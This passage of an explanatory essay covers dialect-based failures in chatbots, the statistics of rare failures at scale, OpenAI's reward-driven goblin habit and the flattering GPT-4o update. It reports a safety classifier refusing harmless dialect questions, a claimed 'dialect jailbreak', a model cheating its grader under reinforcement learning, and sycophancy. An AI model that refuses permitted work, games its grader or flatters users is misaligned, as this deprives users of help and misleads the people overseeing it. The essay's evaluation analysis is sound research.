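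The same switch can hide the failure from testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers disagreed about how to score blocked requests after Fable 5's release. Artificial Analysis counted the replacement model's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. If Mizan's developers had counted replacement answers, Fable 5 would probably have scored about as well as its siblings, and nobody would have had a reason to look for refusals. Anthropic's overall figure could also hide the problem. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average could easily conceal a much higher rate for one dialect.

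Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Mizan. The closest thing to a fix came with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the change as an answer to developers' complaints. Part of the drop comes from Anthropic's new policy of allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

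None of these announcements mentions dialects, so they don't show whether the seven questions now get through. A fix doesn't have to wait for a new model, though. In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier on Fable 5 itself, and interventions on elementary biology and medical questions fell by 85%.

### An audit of Amazon's shopping chatbot

Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, nearly always replied, but it was more likely to reply badly to some dialects of English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus through the ordinary Amazon app, so the results cover the whole product that shoppers use, including its search and catalogue access.

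The researchers began with questions that Amazon had suggested or that shoppers had really asked, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote each question in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. It applies grammatical rules from a linguists' database, with a probability that depends on how common each feature is in the dialect. The researchers also kept the standard American version, and made every version less formal in three steps, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and then adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts from 30 questions, each in six varieties of English and four levels of formality.

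Some earlier audits compared tweets in African American English with "translations" by paid workers. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had often changed more than the dialect. In over 10% of cases, the original contained more swear words than the translation, so a model might respond to the swearing rather than the dialect. Text generated by a program avoids this problem, but its version of a dialect may differ from what speakers would type.

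The researchers marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed to lack information, and as incorrect if it was factually wrong or didn't point to the relevant part of the product page. Unsure answers were significantly more common for Indian and Singaporean English than for standard American English. Incorrect answers were significantly more common for those two dialects and for African American English. Typing errors worsened the results, more so in the dialect prompts than in the standard ones.

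Much of the trouble arose when questions left out "is" or "are", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, for example in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a particular product included the verb, Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases, or 6%. Without the verb, it was wrong in 25 of 36, or 69%. In those cases it ignored the question and searched for other products, probably because "jacket machine washable" looks like a search query, although the audit did not test this.

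The difference is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but the 36 prompts are not independent tests. The two groups total 144 prompts, which would fit just six questions in 24 versions each. The finding is well supported for questions like the one about the jacket, but less so for other questions people ask Rufus.

Harvey and colleagues also built an imitation of Rufus from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online as Amazon's. It matched the real chatbot more than 90% of the time on whether an answer was unsure, but a high match rate would be easy to reach if most answers from both systems were confident. The imitation had no access to products, so the researchers could not use it to check the much larger effect on incorrect answers.

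### Accuracy over thousands of questions

An audit by hand can cover only a few hundred prompts. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used the same rewriting program on three large sets of questions with fixed answer choices. BoolQ consists of real Google queries, SciQ covers school science, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion. The researchers rewrote only the questions and left the answer choices in standard English.

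Accuracy usually fell slightly. On questions in Singaporean English, which caused the most consistent losses, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 87.7% to 84.6% on BoolQ, from 97.7% to 96.1% on SciQ and from 71.5% to 68.7% on MMLU. African American English lowered its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

The largest loss on any set was 6.1 points, for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU in Chicano English, but that figure is probably misleading. The program changed only 6,772 MMLU questions into Chicano English, and Pan and colleagues compared the score on those with the standard English score on 11,672. The smaller set may have been harder. When they looked only at questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, Chicano English hurt performance less than any other dialect.

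The study's headline figure, a loss of about 20 points, also needs care because it counts only questions that a model first got right in standard English. On MMLU, Gemma 2B, the smallest model, got 21.6% of those questions wrong in Singaporean English. But its overall score stayed at 34.1%, because it also got right a similar number of questions that it had missed in standard English. A model that is mostly guessing will change many answers after any rewording, so the change in overall accuracy is a better guide to what a user loses.

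As with Rufus, a few grammatical features caused much of the harm. Pan and colleagues applied rules one at a time and singled out three: "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's some milk in the fridge"), a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all". On questions where one of these applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the full dialect. Dropping "the" rarely mattered. All three models were small or are now old, so the losses may differ in size on current systems.

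### When dialect seemed to reduce refusals

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond when users state their identity and when they only suggest it through dialect. They gave two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In three versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English.

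Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. Nearly 98% of what Haq and Saldías counted as refusals were "soft" ones, in which Gemma neither completed the task nor cited a policy. For example, it might ask the user for the full prompt.

| Version of the instruction | Soft refusals | Share of about 2,200 replies |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| User says he is White or Singaporean (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
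| African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Plain standard English | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | 0.7% |

Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past safety training that reacts to explicit mentions of identity. Their refusal counts support only part of this. African American English drew far fewer refusals than the statement "I'm Black", but slightly more than plain English with no stated identity. Only Singlish drew fewer refusals than plain English, and that may be due to the wording of the single Singlish instruction the researchers used.

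Stating an identity seemed to matter. The instructions for the Black and White profiles differed in one word, and Haq and Saldías estimate that this word raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points. But the White and Singaporean profiles also drew many more refusals than plain English, so much of the increase came from something the profiles had in common, perhaps the chatty introduction about the user's job. It is also unclear whether safety training caused the refusals, because when a model receives half a sentence and responds by requesting the rest, the cause may just be confusion.

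### Why the results point in different directions

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because a refusal and a wrong answer are different outcomes. The same dialect could make a model less likely to refuse and more likely to misunderstand. Pan and colleagues measured only whether the chosen answer was right. Haq and Saldías scored how closely a reply resembled the Wikipedia text, which does not directly measure factual accuracy. Their scores differed between the groups by about 0.01 or less on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

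The studies also used dialect in different places. In the studies of Rufus and of multiple-choice tests, the question itself was in dialect, so a model that misread the grammar could misunderstand what was being asked. Haq and Saldías put only the instruction in dialect and left the subject matter in standard English, which gave Gemma much less to misunderstand. In Mizan's refused questions, the user was asking about the dialect word itself.

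The systems differed too. Fable 5 had a separate classifier with a wide safety margin, and such a classifier can block requests that the model would have answered correctly. Haq and Saldías ran Gemma and Qwen on their own computers to avoid hidden filters like this, so their results are little evidence of how a classifier handles dialect. A classifier could block harmless words because it doesn't recognise them, or miss a dangerous request for the same reason. Even the two models they tested differed, with one refusing hundreds of times and the other never refusing.

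### Narrow failures and broad gaps in quality

Mizan's refusals are a narrow failure, in which a few inputs fail completely while similar ones succeed. The evidence comes from individual questions. The same seven questions failed in every run, Fable 5 answered nearly all the others correctly, and the API returned a specific reason for each block. An average score alone could not have identified the problem, because a model that knew less Iraqi Arabic could have had the same average.

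A broad gap in quality is a small rise in errors across many kinds of request. To measure it, researchers need many questions, each written in both varieties. On a 50-question test, each question counts for two points, so most of the losses in Pan and colleagues' study would amount to only one or two questions. A test with thousands of questions can measure smaller losses, but a few refusals barely change its score. Seven refusals among MMLU's roughly 11,600 questions in Singaporean English would lower the score by only 0.06 points.

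Mizan offers less evidence of a broad dialect gap than it suggests. It reports that most models score 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi part than on the standard Arabic part, and attributes the difference to dialect. But the Iraqi part includes the official letters, on which no model scored above 56.4%, and the standard Arabic part has no equivalent task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 84.4% on the Iraqi part overall and 53.7% on the letters, so it must have averaged nearly 100% on the dialect and knowledge questions, which means its gap comes from the letters.

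ArabCulture-Dialogue provides better evidence for Arabic, with 6,942 everyday scenes and conversations in both standard Arabic and local dialects. Every model tested did worse in dialect, according to *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding*, an account from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where the team works. Strong models could still interpret the culture but had trouble replying in the right dialect.

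Average scores can make a narrow failure look like a broad one. Amazon's chatbot Rufus did somewhat worse on average for speakers of African American and Singaporean English, but sorting the same answers by grammar showed that one missing verb made it fail more than two-thirds of the time on certain questions. Amazon could fix that by training Rufus on questions without the verb, whereas a problem spread over dozens of grammatical features would need much more varied training data.

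## Why does wide use make rare failures certain while small tests miss them?

A test of 10,000 prompts can find nothing wrong with a model that then fails thousands of times a day in public, even though its failure rate per prompt has not changed. An invented example makes the sums easy to follow. Suppose that one in every 2,000 prompts to a chatbot is in a certain dialect, and that the chatbot fails on 12% of those prompts and on no others. The 12% matches the rate at which Fable 5 returned nothing on Mizan's dialect comprehension questions, while the 1 in 2,000 is simply an assumption. The overall failure rate is then:

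1/2,000 × 0.12 = 0.00006, or 6 failures in 100,000 prompts

### How many prompts do people send?

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The best available message count is from mid-2025, when more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT and sending it over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a running tally by the marketing site Superlines, still lists this as OpenAI's latest official daily figure.

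The true number is probably higher now. The 2025 figures average about 3.6 messages a day per weekly user, and at that rate 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion. But the rate may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, which would raise the average, while a large intake of new users would lower it. The example uses a billion prompts a day as a cautious round number for a leading chatbot.

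### From a failure rate to a number of failures

If a model receives N prompts and each has a probability p of causing a failure, the expected number of failures is Np. In the example, a random test of 10,000 prompts should produce 0.6 failures on average, and a day of public use should produce 60,000. These averages hold even if the failures come in clusters.

The chance of seeing at least one failure takes another step. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one failure is:

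1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). For the test of 10,000 prompts this is e^(−0.6), so the test has about a 55% chance of finding no failures.

| Random prompts | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 billion | 60,000 | practically 100% |

Someone who sends ten prompts a day would take nearly three years to send 10,000, while a service that receives a billion prompts a day gets that many in less than a second.

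Even a failure that occurs on only one prompt in a billion has a 63% chance of appearing on any given day of such use, and a 99.9% chance within a week. This is why *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events as "eventual certainties" at large scale, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect that behaviour nobody saw during development will become prominent after release. But if p is exactly zero, the failure never happens, however many prompts arrive. Services that discard the least likely tokens before each draw make some outputs impossible in this way.

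An estimate of Np is only as accurate as the estimate of p, which depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model to 90 prompts and projected the number of incidents under three definitions. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the second added failures to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. The projection gave every prompt equal weight, so it would be accurate for a real service only if users sent prompts like these in roughly equal proportions.

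### What a test without failures can show

Suppose that a tester runs n independent prompts and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to limit it is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

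p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above that limit, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

In the example, a test of 10,000 prompts with no failures can't rule out a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which is five times the true rate and would mean 300,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to the true rate would take 50,000 prompts with no failures. To be 95% confident of averaging no more than one failure a day, the company would need three billion prompts with no failures, which is three times its daily traffic.

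Tests can be very large when a program can generate the questions and mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used templates to generate maths problems, with an evaluation size of one million. Even when a model made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.3 in a million. This limit is 5.3 instead of 3 because it uses a stricter standard, under which a model failing at that rate would have only a 0.5% chance of making no mistakes. On one template, two models had estimated failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Either model would average less than one mistake on a test of 1,000 questions, so a test of that size could hardly distinguish them.

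A small test can still be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a test is to find no failures under two possible failure rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, finding no failures is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 200 as if it is 1 in 100. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates. When failures are rare, a tester learns more from one bad answer than from finding none.

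Choosing better prompts can help far more than adding prompts. The random test of 10,000 contains only about five prompts in the dialect, and the rest cannot reveal the fault. The chance that fifty dialect prompts would all miss it is 0.88^50, or about 0.2%. By Kaur's measure, seeing no failures in fifty dialect prompts would be 27 times as likely at a dialect failure rate of 6% as at 12%. Seeing none in 10,000 random prompts would be only 1.35 times as likely at half the assumed overall failure rate as at the full rate.

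Kaur makes a similar point about red teaming. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones. One failed attempt is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a test for a 1-in-1,000 failure. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of model provides no such evidence.

### When failures are not independent

In real use, the same people encounter the same fault repeatedly. Suppose each user of the example chatbot sends ten prompts a day, so a billion prompts come from 100 million users, and 50,000 of those users always write in the dialect. They receive all 60,000 of the day's failures. About 36,000 of them get at least one bad answer on the first day, and nearly all of them do within a week.

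This clustering also weakens a test that takes its prompts from real conversations. If the 10,000 test prompts came from 1,000 users, with ten from each, the expected number of failures would still be 0.6. But the chance of finding none would rise from 55% to 70%, because most such samples would include no dialect speaker. With 100 users and 100 prompts from each, the chance would be 95%. The rule of three would be far too optimistic for that test, because its 10,000 prompts provide only 100 chances to include a dialect speaker.

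A test can also miss a failure because its prompts are too similar. The 12% failure rate could mean that every dialect prompt fails 12% of the time, or that 12% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. Mizan's refusals were closer to the second pattern, since the same seven questions failed in every run. Running one dialect prompt fifty times would almost certainly expose the fault if every prompt fails occasionally, but would have an 88% chance of missing it if only certain prompts fail. Running fifty different dialect prompts would almost certainly expose it either way.

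The million trials in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* have a related limit, because success on one template is weak evidence of success on a differently worded problem. If everyone writing a test uses standard English, the test may contain no dialect prompts, and then adding more prompts by the same people would not help.

Research on conventional software supports this caution. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. But Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice. They also found cases where a clean record gives less confidence than one with some failures. A plausible reason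 is that a few scattered failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a clean record could come from a system that works well for long periods and then fails repeatedly.

### How much of the traffic has a test never sampled?

The sums so far assume that the tester knows about the dialect. Usually nobody has a complete list of the dialects, settings and writing habits that might matter. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking, gives a way to measure what a random sample has missed. The tester sorts the n prompts into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. Then:

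share of traffic from unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ n

Suppose 10,000 random prompts include 150 varieties of language that appear once each. Then an estimated 1.5% of all traffic comes from varieties that aren't in the sample, or 15 million prompts a day if the total is a billion.

The estimate works because kinds that appear once are only just common enough to be in the sample, and chance will have left out many others like them. A kind that makes up a share s of the traffic appears exactly once in a sample of n prompts with probability n × s × (1 − s)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of s × (1 − s)^(n−1), which is the expected share of traffic from kinds missing from a sample of n − 1 prompts. For a large sample, this is almost the same as the share missing from n prompts.

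How much traffic seems unseen depends on how finely the tester sorts prompts into kinds. If all English prompts count as one kind, the tester will miss an unseen English dialect, but if every wording counts as a separate kind, nearly all traffic will seem unseen. The sample must also come from real traffic, because hand-written prompts can only show what their authors tend to write.

A test can also include a kind of input too few times to reveal a fault. A test of 10,000 prompts would usually include the dialect in the example, but only about five times, and five dialect prompts have a 53% chance of missing the fault.

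Testers can apply the same formula to faults. If 10,000 answers reveal several faults and five of them appear only once, the chance that the next answer shows a new fault is about 5 in 10,000. If the test reveals no faults, the formula gives zero, which is too reassuring. The rule of three gives a safer upper limit of 3 in 10,000. Neither method identifies the missing faults. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

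### The older argument about software

Engineers who worked on aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same statistical problem decades before chatbots. Two 1993 papers argued that testing could not establish the extremely low failure rates that such systems required.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for a program that receives a steady stream of inputs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

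Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by treating probability as a measure of belief. They imagined an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is then:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one in two. By the same rule, if the chatbot handled 10,000 prompts without a failure, it would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of handling a billion more without one. An assessor who already had good reasons to trust the program could expect better odds. But an assessor who is very confident in a program after a short test must have been nearly as confident before it.

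Finding and fixing faults closes the gap slowly, because the most common faults tend to appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Among 5,000 customers, each such fault would cause an error about once a year, though any one customer would probably never see it. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

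Adding a second program as a safeguard helps less than it would if the two programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent failures would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so different programs tend to fail on the same ones. A chatbot and its safety filter could likewise both fail on an unfamiliar dialect, in which case multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate how often they fail together.

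### Assumptions and replies

The 1993 calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, that test inputs resemble those in real use, and that testers can recognise a wrong answer. Butler and Finelli argue that a changing failure rate would require even more testing. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in tests. If such a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would be expected to take only 16 days. Developers of language models can also speed up testing by running thousands of conversations at once. But the released service handles thousands at once too, so it soon processes more conversations than the test did.

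Other researchers have looked for ways to make stronger claims from limited testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road tests of self-driving cars with earlier evidence. An assessor states a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the method uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend this approach to worst-case predictions of future operation without failure. These methods make good use of earlier evidence, but someone still has to justify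 that evidence. For a chatbot, an earlier model's good record is weaker evidence about a new model if training has changed the new one in unknown ways.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini maintained their basic argument from 1993 but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Some engineers had rejected probabilities for design faults altogether, and others had cited the 1993 argument to defend certifying software without any figure. Littlewood and Strigini replied to both that the uncertainty exists either way and that probability is the natural way to reason about it.

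They acknowledged that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but longer tests make errors in the testing equipment and in the marking of answers more important. The same applies to graders of language models. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms in the test of 10,000 prompts, where the expected number of real failures is only 0.6. A grader that overlooks the failure would produce a clean result however many prompts the test contained.

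How much the old argument limits chatbot testing depends on the failure rate a company can accept. For a harmless oddity, that might be one in 100,000, and a test of 300,000 representative prompts with no failures could support that rate at 95% confidence. For the most dangerous answers, even one in a billion might be too many, and supporting that rate by random testing would take more prompts than ChatGPT received in a day when OpenAI last disclosed the figure.

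## How can a change in behaviour pass the tests and trials before release?

In its system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, OpenAI used a method called simulated deployment to estimate that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns, or about one in 1,800, might break its harassment policy. The company was therefore examining enough realistic conversations to measure fairly rare behaviour. It had also tried the method on GPT-5.4. Both models had a habit of mentioning goblins, but OpenAI was using the method to look for predefined safety problems, which didn't include goblin metaphors.

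A test can therefore contain many examples of a failure and still miss it if nobody has told a grader to look for it. The goblins were mostly a harmless oddity. A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and that failure was widespread.

### How OpenAI came to count goblins

Most faults in a model lower an evaluation score or cause a jump in a training measurement, which points engineers to a particular change. According to OpenAI, the goblins did neither, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

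After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. This first count showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but a small test might have missed it even if it had counted the right word. Suppose the word had appeared in one of every 10,000 answers before the launch. A test of 10,000 answers from each version would produce about one mention from the old model and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200,000 answers from each, the expected counts would be 20 and 55. The standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is roughly the square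 root of their sum, here about 8.7. The gap of 35 is about four times that, and would rarely arise by chance. A program can search 200,000 answers in moments once someone has chosen which word to count.

A few months later, staff and users noticed an even bigger rise with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI sorted the mentions by the personality each user had chosen, and "Nerdy" stood out. Dividing its 66.7% of goblin mentions by its 2.5% of responses, and doing the same for all other responses, gives their relative rates:

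- "Nerdy" responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- all other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

One rate is about 78 times the other. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly, so it looked at how it had trained that personality.

### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither word. The "Nerdy" reward favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

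The reward did not directly explain the mentions of goblins outside "Nerdy" answers, which had increased by nearly the same proportion during training. Two rates can grow by the same proportion and still be very different. For example, if mentions went from 1% to 5% of "Nerdy" answers, they might go from 0.01% to 0.05% of the others. The second rise is tiny, but it affects nearly everyone who uses the product.

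Training later models on reused answers can then keep the habit going even if nobody rewards it again. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5, it also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Counting the words alone would not have shown which were tics.

### Why a habit can escape its setting

The goblins were among the cases that led Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, to study when a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. The researchers then ran each model under its own prompt and under the others, and calculated:

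narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

A strong habit that stays in its setting has a high narrowness, and one that appears equally everywhere has a narrowness of zero.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default would change this shared part, so the habit would spread. Training under a more unusual prompt would mostly change behaviour specific to that prompt. To measure closeness, they averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and compared the averages. Habits tended to be narrower when the training prompt was further from the default, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

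A goblin habit trained under a "playful mentor" prompt mostly stayed there, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. But if a model had first learned to mention goblins under the default prompt, the effect of further goblin training under other prompts was much less confined, with an average narrowness of 4.8 points instead of 63.5. OpenAI's loop might have worked similarly, with reused answers putting goblins into the default persona before later training strengthened them. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't describe the order of its training stages in enough detail to check.

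There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from another, whereas OpenAI compared proportional increases. Subtraction could make a habit that is 78 times as common in one setting look confined to that setting, even after it had spread to everyone else. The small models also learned from examples written to include the word "goblin", which teaches the word much more strongly than a reward that tends to favour it.

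The same study offers a possible remedy, which is to penalise a model for changing its default behaviour while it learns something under another prompt:

total loss = loss on the new task + divergence from the original model under the default prompt

The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. Zhao and colleagues tried penalising this divergence while training Qwen to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The habit normally spreads widely to other prompts. Without the penalty, Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. With the penalty, the figures were 61% and 4.5%.

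This remedy has a large advantage over any count because nobody needs to know in advance which habit to look for. It could also block improvements that a developer wants everywhere, but in a coding experiment it mostly didn't. Reinforcement learning had taught Qwen to cheat the program that marked its work in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt. The penalty cut this to 0.2% or less, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. It is unknown whether the same would hold for a model the size of GPT-5.5.

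### What each repair could achieve

OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell. The earlier figures imply that if former "Nerdy" users began to see goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, about 34% of the previous total would remain.

OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes dealt with the cause but came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the "Nerdy" personality.

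This time employees noticed the habit before release, as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the line that OpenAI added to Codex's instructions, which bans mention of goblins, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The line works only in software that includes it. Arena, a site that compares models, posted a chart of creature words in its own traffic and noted that it gave the models no such instruction, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*.

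The post's author had also spent about an hour trying to provoke the habit, collecting ten answers per prompt. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" all ten times. It mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence that the habit was not a training artefact, but OpenAI soon confirmed that it was.

Ten answers were too few, since a habit that appears in 1% of answers has a 90% chance of being absent from ten. The prompts were also unsuitable. The habit was to use creatures as metaphors, and a request to name an animal leaves no room for a metaphor, so collecting thousands more answers would not have helped. One reader who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, and then praised its goblins, reported getting them in every other turn of that conversation.

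### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A small sample was enough to find the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

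The results on OpenAI's evaluation sets also generally looked good, but none of the sets used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to put pleasing users ahead of honesty. OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Its researchers were studying related problems, but that research had not become part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

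Only the expert testers came close to identifying the problem, and accounts differ on how close they came. OpenAI wrote that some of them felt the model was slightly "off", but that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

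OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers, and it released the update because the people who had tried it liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests of the separate changes could easily have missed this. The A/B test covered the finished model, but it relied on users' approval, as the new reward did. If approval favoured sycophantic answers in training, it probably did so in the trial too.

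The two-day release began on Thursday 24 April. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the change affected its default personality. Complaints began right away. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

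The rollback probably didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, whose gains in science and coding it wanted to keep. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them.

### Why a larger trial would not have helped

Suppose a flattering model gives worse advice than its predecessor, but 52% of users prefer its answers in side-by-side comparisons. The worse model has about a 62% chance of winning a majority in a trial with 100 independent comparisons, and over a 99.99% chance with 10,000. It is more likely to win the larger trial because that trial measures users' preferences more accurately.

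Statisticians separate these two sources of error. For an average of n independent measurements:

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

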